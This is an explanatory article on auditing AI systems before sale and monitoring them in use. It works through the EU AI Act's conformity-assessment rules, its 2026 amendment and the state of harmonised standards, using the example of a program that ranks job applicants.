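# Common criteria for auditing AI systems before they are sold and monitoring them in use

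## What it means to audit an AI system before sale and after it

An audit of an AI system checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and ends in a reasoned conclusion. Auditors can do this before the system is first sold, using tests and documents, or once it is in use, when they can look at what happened to the people using it. Electrical goods and medical devices have long undergone both kinds of check, and computer security has had a shared scheme, the Common Criteria, since the 1990s. Governments and standards bodies are still debating what an auditor of AI systems must check, what evidence counts and who is qualified to judge it.

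Writers on AI auditing often use its basic terms interchangeably. An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system does, such as how often a hiring program puts a qualified applicant among its top ten. An auditor compares the result with a requirement, and also draws on design records, interviews and logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable models, uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a system or its developer. It reserves "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training.

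Certification is a formal statement, from someone independent of the maker and user, that something meets its requirements. If the maker issues the statement, it is a supplier's declaration. Suppliers generally issue their own declarations where a faulty product would do little harm, where penalties are suitable, or where bad products can be removed from the market, according to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST. Neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee, according to Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the international definition.

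Conformity assessment is the general term for auditing an AI system before sale and monitoring it in use. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two big international standards bodies, defines it as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The result can be negative, meaning that the requirements are not fulfilled. The thing assessed can be a product, a process, a claim, a person or an organisation. This breadth causes trouble with AI because an auditor can find a company's procedures in order and still know little about its software.

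### Who checks whom

First, a laboratory tests the product, or an auditor examines it and the records behind it. A certification body reviews that evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate. An accreditation body then checks whether the certification body and the laboratory have competent staff, use consistent methods and make impartial decisions. Accreditation bodies also examine one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has run the worldwide arrangement for this since 1 January 2026, when it replaced two older organisations.

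In a chain of supervision, only the certifiers at the bottom examine the product. An accreditor can confirm that a certifier knows how to check hiring software without examining any hiring software. So a long chain adds little if the requirements that certifiers check products against are poor.

Auditors also differ in whom they work for. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguishes between an organisation's audit of itself, a customer's audit of its supplier, and an outside audit for certification or for a regulator.

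*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines the parties involved. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. Placing a system on the market means first making it available on the EU market, whether paid or free. A notified body is an outside organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A notifying authority is a public authority that designates and monitors notified bodies, and a market surveillance authority is a public authority that checks products already on the market. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but kept these definitions.

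### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company builds a program that reads and ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs. The software company is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. If the supermarket had commissioned the program and run it under its own name, it would also be a provider. European law lets the provider of a hiring system carry out the conformity assessment itself, so a notified body may never be involved.

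*Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) is a white paper from a workshop of German security officials, testing firms and researchers. It divides the life of an AI system into planning, data collection, training, evaluation on separate data, and operation. An auditor can learn something different at each step.

Before writing any code, the engineers have to decide what a good applicant is. They might choose "someone an employer hired who then stayed a year". An auditor with the planning notes can object that staying a year depends on shift patterns and bus routes as well as on the worker, and that the records contain nothing about people who were never hired. The company then gathers old applications, trains its model on some of them and holds the rest back. The auditor can ask where the records came from and which groups rarely appear in them, check how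 well the program ranks applicants it wasn't trained on, and test it with pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. The auditor can also read the instructions for use, in which the provider states what the program is for.

An audit before sale examines the program under conditions that somebody chose. The auditor cannot know who will apply to the supermarket, or whether its recruiters will read the whole ranking or only the first ten names. The chain might also start using the tool to pick managers in the second year, although the provider tested it on warehouse staff.

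Once the supermarket starts using the program, there are logs of real rankings, records of who got an interview, complaints, and cases in which recruiters overruled it. The program also changes, because the provider will sooner or later replace its language model with a newer one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models with 24,024 paired job postings for each, found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. A program could therefore pass its check with one model and acquire the opposite bias through an update.

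Some things stay hidden even after a system is in use. When a system screens job applicants, nobody sees how the rejected ones would have done in the job. The provider has to monitor the system but often does not run it. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the first draft of the AI Act, points out that the user or a third party may hold the logs, depending on the contract. Harm may also come to light through a lawsuit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

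| | Before placing on the market | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the ranking program meet its requirements under test? | Does it still meet them, and what is happening to applicants? |
| Evidence available | Held-back test data, paired résumés, design records, code, instructions for use | Logs of real rankings, interview and hiring records, overrides, complaints, incidents |
| Who acts | The provider, in some cases with a notified body | The provider monitors, the deployer supplies much of the data, public authorities investigate |
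| When | Before first supply, and again after a substantial modification | Throughout the system's life, and after incidents or complaints |
| What follows from failure | The provider repairs the program or keeps it off the market | The provider corrects, withdraws or disables it; authorities can enforce; applicants can sue |

### Why neither check replaces the other

Mökander and colleagues explain the difference using three kinds of audit. Functionality audits examine the reasons for using a system, code audits examine its source code, and impact audits examine the type, severity and spread of its effects. The check before sale has elements of functionality and code auditing. Monitoring in use adds impact auditing, which matters most for systems that keep learning after release.

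For some products, good enough monitoring may make the check before sale almost a formality. The conditions that Carnahan and Phelps give for trusting a supplier's own declaration suggest which ones: those with low stakes, real penalties and an easy recall. Hiring systems fit these conditions badly, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so complaints arrive late or not at all, and a recall cannot give back a job that went to someone else. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly notes that when outside audits begin only after deployment, repairs can come late and harm can spread in the meantime. Monitoring also depends on work done before the sale, because the provider has to build the program to keep logs and record its initial performance so that later results can be compared with it.

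The evidence about updates shows that even a thorough check before sale is not enough. Even if the software were never updated, the supermarket's applicants would change over time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it may mislead "within days or weeks".

### Why a hiring program is harder to audit than a toaster

A laboratory can run a fixed set of electrical and heat tests on one toaster and expect the next hundred thousand off the production line to behave the same way, so checks after sale can largely repeat the checks before it. Carnahan and Phelps describe how the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the marketplace, retest them and report every year. For a hiring program, repeating the original tests would detect a change in the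 model but not a change in the applicants.

Berghoff and colleagues name three obstacles. First, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Thirty yes-or-no facts about an applicant already allow more than a billion combinations, and résumés, which are free text, allow far more. Second, the system's behaviour depends strongly on its training data, so an error or deliberate manipulation there can have serious consequences. Third, a neural network consists of millions of adjustable numbers, and people cannot simply read its inner structure, which makes faults hard to find and fix.

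Language models are harder to audit because they can give different answers to the same question. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), which had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants rate résumés in repeated trials, found that the consistency of the ratings "varied dramatically" between assistants. One test run therefore establishes little, and the auditor has to report how much the results vary. Providers also update these models often. Some products can do many jobs, such as ranking résumés and drafting contracts, so their standard cannot be about one job, as a toaster's can.

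AI systems can still be audited. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability (whether a system can be checked systematically and independently) from transparency (whether information about it is available) and explainability (whether people can follow its decisions). With good logs and traceable data, an auditor can check a good deal about a system that nobody can fully explain. How much they can check depends on the property. In 2022, Berghoff and colleagues scored the state of the art with rough ratings that they said were based on intuition. They rated risk management and the traceability of design decisions as the most auditable, since older audit methods still apply. In their ratings, security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most progress.

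### What a shared standard has to specify

Two competent auditors who check the same hiring program should reach the same conclusion, or at least be able to explain why they differ. A standard has to specify the following to make that possible.

- The object audited. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: a standard that covers only the cord cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe, because the heating element is in the pot. With the hiring program, the object might be the language model alone, the whole product, or the product together with the supermarket's cut-off score and its recruiters.
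- The criteria, meaning requirements precise enough for evidence to show whether the system meets them. The 2021 draft of the AI Act called for data sets "free of errors", which Mökander and colleagues thought infeasible in practice. They warned that people treat requirements of that sort as boxes to tick.
- The test methods. *Beyond the Name* (2026) ran 41,717 paired comparisons of résumés and found that forcing a model to choose one of two could produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, as if one group were getting through at 39 per cent of the other's rate. The format of the question and the position of the résumés had created the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, likewise found that being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured.
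- The pass marks: the measured value at which a criterion counts as met. "Similar treatment of men and women" is no use to an auditor until someone has said how similar.
- The evidence that the provider and the auditor must keep, including the exact version of the software, so that someone else can repeat the work.
- The auditor's access. Sending résumés through the public interface is one thing. Reading the training records and interviewing the engineers is another, and supports a stronger conclusion.
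- The auditor's competence, which for this example takes in statistics and employment practice as well as software.
- The auditor's independence: who chooses and pays them, and whether they may go and work for the provider next year.
- How long the conclusion stays valid. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to carry its assumptions with it and to lapse automatically when a key one stops being true.
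- What triggers a new check. In European law one trigger is a substantial modification, a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A serious incident or a run of complaints could be others.

People disagree about whether audits should wait until all this is in place. When the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked for comments, respondents split over whether independent audits are possible before there are agreed criteria for every aspect of a system. Some feared "audit-washing", the use of weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) favored starting, since audits should at the very least be able to validate what a company claims about its system's performance and limits, and about its internal controls. That seems right, though a first audit would be modest. An auditor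 can already check whether the hiring program ranks held-back applicants as accurately as its provider advertises, but can't certify that it ranks them fairly until somebody has specified what fair means, how to measure it and how large a gap is too large.

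## What European law requires before sale and after it

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law so far to require checks both before sale and in use. It specifies what a provider must have in place, who examines it, and what duties the provider has to the authorities afterwards. It does not set a limit on how large a gap between groups of applicants can be. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed its main duties for hiring programs until December 2027, so there are no results yet by which to judge them.

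The duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Programs that rank job applicants are on the list. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it has no material influence on decisions, but not if the system profiles individuals, and ranking applicants by their résumés is profiling.

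Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the company that makes it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act with the recent changes marked.

| Article | What the provider must have | In the hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A continuing process for finding and reducing risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse, with tests against thresholds fixed in advance | Considering that a customer might use a warehouse tool to pick managers |
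| 10, data | Data sets that are relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible" free of errors, plus a search for bias | Asking which groups rarely appear in the old applications |
| 11, technical documentation | A file, complete before sale and kept up to date, that demonstrates compliance | Design choices, test results, monitoring plan |
| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs over the system's lifetime | A record of each ranking |
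| 13, information for deployers | Instructions covering purpose, accuracy and known limits | A warning about jobs on which nobody has tested the program |
| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Recruiters can depart from the ranking |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | An "appropriate" level of each, with accuracy figures in the instructions | A stated error rate, and resistance to résumés with hidden text |
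| 17, quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data, changes, monitoring and incident reports | A rule for who approves a new model |

An auditor would struggle to fail a system on this wording alone, because the provider must test against thresholds set in advance but chooses those thresholds itself. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the missing detail, but they are late. A provider that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers.

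### Who carries out the check before sale

Article 43 of the Act sets the assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves, a procedure called internal control, only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are the Commission's substitute for those standards. According to *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, a reproduction of the Act's text, they must go to a notified body if neither standards nor common specifications exist, if they have applied the standard only partly or not at all, if they have not applied available common specifications, or if the EU has published the standard with a restriction. In the last case, they need the notified body only for the restricted part.

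For every other use on the list, including hiring, the provider always uses internal control. Oddly, if no standard exists, a company selling face recognition must bring in an outside assessor, while a company selling hiring software may interpret the law's requirements by itself.

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024), another copy of the legal text, shows how short the procedure is:

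1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the plans for monitoring after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

All three steps compare the provider's work with the law or with the provider's own file. None requires the provider to run a new test, though the file should already contain test results.

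The procedure with a notified body is much longer. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the provider applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. It submits the documentation of its quality management system and the technical file of each AI system concerned. The notified body first decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, then examines the technical file. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate.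 If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

After certification, the provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the provider periodically, can enter the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and may test those systems again. Certificates expire after at most four years for systems on the Annex III list and five for products. Under internal control, no outside body audits the provider, and the assessment has no expiry date.

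*EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a compliance guide, describes three steps that follow a successful assessment. The provider signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years, affixes the CE mark (the sign that a product meets EU rules), and registers the system in an EU database. For the hiring program, then, the provider writes the file, checks it and signs the declaration.

### Duties once the system is in use

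The provider must also run post-market monitoring. *Article 72*, as amended, requires it to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout the system's lifetime, to evaluate whether it still complies. Waiting for complaints would not satisfy this requirement. The data "may be provided by deployers", so the provider still faces the problem that its customer may hold the logs. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the provider must write it before the sale.

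Serious incidents must be reported to the authorities. The Act, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring program would be such a breach.

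The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which is roughly one that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

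These deadlines suit a machine that injures somebody better than a ranking program. An injury is obvious, whereas a bias against older applicants may show up only when somebody compares thousands of rankings. Until the provider or the supermarket does so, the provider may not know about the bias, in which case the 15 days do not start.

The supermarket also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using such a system. If it has reason to think that the program presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. It does not have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty falls on public bodies, private companies providing public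 services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. A state-run employment agency would have to make that assessment for the same program.

Market surveillance authorities can demand the provider's documentation and data sets and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code. They can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Under the Act as amended in 2026, equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights now request this material from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. These bodies can still ask a company directly where other laws give them that power.

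The amendment also gave more work to the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisor. The European Union made it the sole supervisor of most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or group of companies, develops both. If a large model developer sold its own hiring program, the AI Office would supervise it and receive its incident reports. If an independent software company built a rival program on the same model, a national authority would usually do so. The AI Office can enter business premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and appoint independent auditors to help it. (General-purpose models themselves come under separate rules and a Code of Practice.)

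### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union attributed the delay to late standards and to member states being slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for specifying where equivalent product rules can replace parts of the AI Act |
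| 2 September 2027 | Its deadline for guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start for the Annex III list, including hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies already working under product laws must have applied for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in products (previously 2 August 2027) |
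| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The amendment formally postpones only three sections of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not postpone the articles on assessment procedures, monitoring and incident reports, but these apply only to high-risk systems. No system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so in practice these articles have no effect until then.

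The amendment delays and weakens the monitoring template. The old wording, still shown in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, including a list of what every plan must contain. The amendment replaces this with guidance, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front) describe the template as voluntary. The European Union wants providers to be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. But two providers of hiring software may then measure different things, which will make it hard for an authority to compare them. Providers will also get the guidance only three months before their duties begin.

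A high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant starting date is exempt from these rules unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment under the Act, provided its design stays the same. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance.

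### Products that already have their own procedures

When AI is part of a medical device or a gas appliance, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. This avoids two separate assessments of one product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) examined the consequences of this approach in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work for the German Accreditation Body.

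One large table covers the product laws to which the AI Act refers. Its rows are the 31 available assessment procedures, and its columns are the categories of product in each law. A cross means that a manufacturer may use that procedure for that product, and numbers beside the crosses show which procedures go together and which are alternatives. Most of the procedures are "modules" from a common EU menu, labelled A to H with variants. In module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. In module B, an outsider examines a specimen or the design, and in module H, an outsider assesses the manufacturer's whole quality system. Module H1 adds an examination of the design to module H and is the most similar to the AI Act's own procedure with a notified body.

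Every module was available for at least one product, but H1 appeared only for lifts and cableways. For many products, the manufacturer can choose a route that doesn't include an audit of its quality system. For example, with medium-risk protective equipment, an outside body examines the product type and the manufacturer then controls its own production. A cableway manufacturer can choose H1 or have an outside body verify each unit instead.

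Inspecting a specimen makes sense for a steel part, since accurate copies of a sound design will also be sound. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this approach suits AI badly because a system may keep learning or behave in ways that no single inspection could predict. How the company handles surprises then matters as much as the specimen, and only repeated visits can show whether the company follows its own procedures. They warn, for example, that a procedure designed to catch faults in physical production could miss a feedback loop that gradually makes a system more biased.

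Their other objection concerns which products count as high-risk. Under the AI Act, this depends on whether the product law requires an outside assessment, and in most product laws that requirement was set without AI in mind. A harmless product that becomes dangerous when AI is added may therefore keep its old classification. The worst case they found is custom-made medical devices. Some of these belong to the highest risk class, such as custom software that informs decisions where an error could kill a patient. But medical-device law requires an outside assessment of custom-made devices only if they are implants. The AI in the others is therefore not classed as high-risk, and none of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to it.

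Jacobs and colleagues also discuss products, such as toys, whose makers can avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. Read literally, the Act would not treat AI in these products as high-risk, because the law doesn't strictly require an outside assessor. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading because it would leave one paragraph of Article 43 with nothing to regulate. The amendment supports their view, since it refers to these products as containing high-risk systems while letting manufacturers keep their choice of procedure.

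Their article appeared a week before the amendment was officially published and discusses only the Commission's proposal for it. The proposal added an assessment of quality management for AI in products, but they feared it would create the opposite problem by deleting the provisions under which a notified body examines the technical file and tests the system. The final text keeps those provisions and adds both the quality-management assessment and the periodic audits. That answers much of the criticism about procedures, at least where a notified body takes part. It is unclear who would carry out the audits where a manufacturer relies on standards and assesses itself, because the added provisions describe only the work of a notified body.

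The gap for custom-made devices remains. Machinery is now almost entirely outside the scheme, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028.

The study analyses legal texts, so it can show that a route omits a check but not that products taking that route have done more harm. An accreditation body also has an interest in outside assessment. However, the table is easy to verify against the laws, and Jacobs and colleagues concluded that the competence requirements for assessors under product laws mostly suit AI well, which favours the existing system.

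### A new model in the same program

Suppose the software company has assessed its hiring program, and a year later replaces the language model inside it with a newer one. The program still ranks applicants, and it needs a new conformity assessment only if the replacement is a substantial modification.

The program's purpose is unchanged, so the answer depends on whether the provider foresaw the replacement in the first assessment and whether the replacement affects compliance. A provider that expects to replace its model every year can include this in its first assessment. This seems reasonable if the plan specifies the tests each new model must pass and the results it must reach. If the provider writes only that "newer models" will follow, almost any replacement could count as foreseen. The Act is more specific about systems that continue to learn after sale. The provider must have determined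 in advance how the system and its performance will change, and documented those changes.

The provider cannot know whether the new model affects compliance without testing it. The earlier finding that racial bias reversed direction between model generations is a good reason not to assume that compliance is unaffected. A careful provider will therefore repeat most of the original tests to find out whether it has to repeat the assessment. Under internal control, however, the provider makes that decision itself, and a careless one can decide that nothing important has changed, at least until an authority questions it. A biometric company with a certificate from a notified body must submit the change to that body.

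Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats this as a version of the old philosophical problem of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew replaces its planks one by one. He describes an AI system by its technical function (such as ranking applicants), its "trustworthiness profile" and its "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of commitments that define proper functioning in the system's setting, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanation. The level is a measure of how well the system meets those commitments at a given time. A system remains the same between two dates if all three are the same on both.

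Ferrario applies these criteria to a hospital program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment. On Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are probably right unless the original commitments already provided for such changes. The new constraints and explanations alter the profile, and the retraining probably reflects a fall in the level.

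The hiring program's function is the same, and so is its profile if the company still promises the same things. Whether it counts as the same program then depends on its level, which in Ferrario's theory combines many properties into one number. Suppose a company averages a score for accuracy and a score for fairness. The old model scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.90 for fairness, and the new one scores 0.90 and 0.80. Both average 0.85, so by this measure the program is the same, although it now treats applicants less fairly. An auditor would have to compare the properties one at a time. Measured scores also vary slightly from test to test, so requiring exact equality is too strict, and somebody has to decide how much variation to allow.

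Ferrario presents the theory as a way to make such judgements open to inspection, and does not claim to have validated a compliance procedure. The theory is useful for this purpose because a provider that had to list its commitments and publish the level of each before and after a replacement could not simply assert that the program is the same. He also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as one system, and thinks the Act gives no test that an auditor could apply to stand-alone systems. For example, if one supermarket interviews the top ten applicants and another interviews everyone above a certain score, evidence from the first supermarket's copy may not hold for the second's.

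Replacing the model in a program first sold before December 2027 brings the program under the high-risk rules for the first time if the replacement is a "significant change" in design. A recital in the original Act treats this phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". Providers of older programs therefore have a reason to stop improving them or to describe each improvement as minor.

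The supermarket might change the program itself, for example by retraining it on its own records. If that is a substantial modification, the supermarket becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over sufficient documentation, disclosing known limits and failures, and giving technical access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The company that supplies the underlying language model must also agree in writing what information and access the hiring company will get. That agreement is a good place to require advance notice of a new model.

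### Whether providers should assess themselves

In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (2025), a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues call for compulsory outside audits of all high-risk systems, before and after sale. They object that internal control leaves the most sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, to the judgement of the companies selling the systems. They also want periodic re-audits, like vehicle inspections, and a central register of results open to authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public.

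The paper's evidence comes from cases in which outsiders exposed problems. Journalists showed that a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. The paper also cites the American lawsuit against Workday, but wrongly implies that a court confirmed a disparate impact. The court had only allowed an age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of a group. Such cases show that a company's internal checks can miss harms, or that the company can find harms and not disclose them. How often this happens is unknown, because companies seldom announce faults they catch before sale. The cases also do not establish that a paid auditor would have found what the journalists found. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could expect business from compulsory audits.

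Cost and a shortage of assessors are strong objections to compulsory outside audits. The fees would burden small providers most. The European Union reported in its amendment that delays in standards and assessment arrangements had already made compliance more burdensome than expected. It is letting notified bodies from product law assess AI systems for 18 months before they have to apply for designation under the AI Act, provided they meet certain conditions. This does not help with hiring software. A new annex lists the codes under which states designate notified bodies, and it has codes for AI in products and for biometric systems but none for employment. If outside audits of hiring software became compulsory now, no notified body would be designated to carry them out, and providers would have to wait or stay off the market.

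A shortage is a reason to delay outside assessment of hiring software, though, not to exempt it permanently. The original Act's recitals described limiting outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase", citing the certifiers' background in product safety. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" to the other listed uses without a new law. In deciding, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Berendt and colleagues want Germany to press the Commission to extend the procedure to all high-risk systems.

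Under the words "or parts thereof", the Commission could leave the first assessment of a hiring program to its provider and require a notified body only to review major changes and audit the company periodically. This would take fewer assessors than a full examination of every product. It would also use them where internal control is weakest, since a provider that replaces its model now decides for itself whether the system needs a new assessment. The assessors would still have to be designated, and they would need a more definite standard than an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

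## What the published and draft standards cover

Standards are supposed to turn phrases such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy into something an auditor can check. By December 2026 only one European standard written for the AI Act had legal effect, and it covers how a provider runs its company. The European standards on bias, accuracy and most other requirements are still drafts. The international standards bodies have published more, but their best-known AI standard is also about management. A Chinese standard for chatbots and similar services sets sample sizes and pass marks.

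### How the European standards fell behind

In May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their members are the national standards bodies, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the committee missed its first deadline, April 2025, and its second, August 2025. Slides from the Council of the EU give the second deadline as August 2026. By then the committee had published only one of the standards.

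CEN and CENELEC sped up their procedure in October 2025. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote of the national bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can now skip the vote as an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. A sound objection may therefore have to wait for the second edition while companies already rely on the first.

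The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Its draft went to enquiry in autumn 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. The Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, about a year after the enquiry (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The draft on risk management entered its German public enquiry on 11 September 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from DIN, the German standards body. At the same pace, the Commission would cite it in about September 2027, less than three months before the duties for hiring programs begin. A draft three months further behind would miss that date.

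The European Commission could adopt common specifications instead, but it told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. As of October 2026, it had not requested standards for general-purpose models, for which it relies on the Code of Practice.

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

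iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces the contents list, definitions and opening clauses of the standard's October 2025 enquiry draft, from which the final text may differ in detail. "Quality" has an unusual meaning in it. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, counts customers' expectations as part of quality. In the European draft, quality means meeting the legal requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring program that recruiters love but that breaks discrimination law would be of poor quality in this sense.

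Before the sale, the provider has to identify the legal requirements for its systems and decide which systems its procedures cover. It then writes a compliance strategy. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, it must choose how to demonstrate compliance: a cited harmonised standard, common specifications, another standard, its own technical solution, or a mixture. Since the Commission has cited no standard for those articles, the software company in the hiring example would have to use one of the last three. Other clauses cover staff competence, design, data management, documentation, and the verification and validation of the system.

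The draft defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation also confirms that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The draft gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory can also validate for use on human serum. The software company could verify that its program ranks past warehouse applicants within a stated error rate. To sell the program for choosing managers, the company would have to validate it for that purpose, because the same requirements might be wrong for choosing managers.

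After the sale, the provider needs procedures for monitoring, changes to the system, serious incidents, its supply chain and "nonconformities", meaning failures to meet a requirement. Corrective action must remove both a failure and its cause. A complaint is defined as a statement that a system breaks the rules or is causing harm, and it can come from someone who isn't a customer, such as a rejected applicant. An annex describes how to consult the people a system affects, but it is "informative", meaning that following it is optional.

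The available clauses contain no pass marks. A provider must have quality objectives, which the draft defines as measurable goals, but the provider sets them. The draft also states that its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. An auditor could therefore check that the software company has a fairness target, measures its program against it and acts when the program misses it. The auditor would have little basis in this standard for objecting to a lax target.

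The legal benefit is equally limited. If a provider follows EN 18286, its quality management system is presumed to meet Article 17. For a hiring program, this covers the first step of internal control, but the company has as much freedom as before in judging the program itself.

### The drafts still to come

Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the committee's main projects as of July 2026. European Parliament Research reported in October that everything except EN 18286 was still in development. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The last column is based on the titles and published scopes, so it shows the kind of requirement to expect rather than the final wording.

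| Legal requirement | Standard | Latest status | Measurable criterion or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited 14 October 2026 | Process; the provider sets its own measurable goals |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry closed 11 November 2026 | Process |
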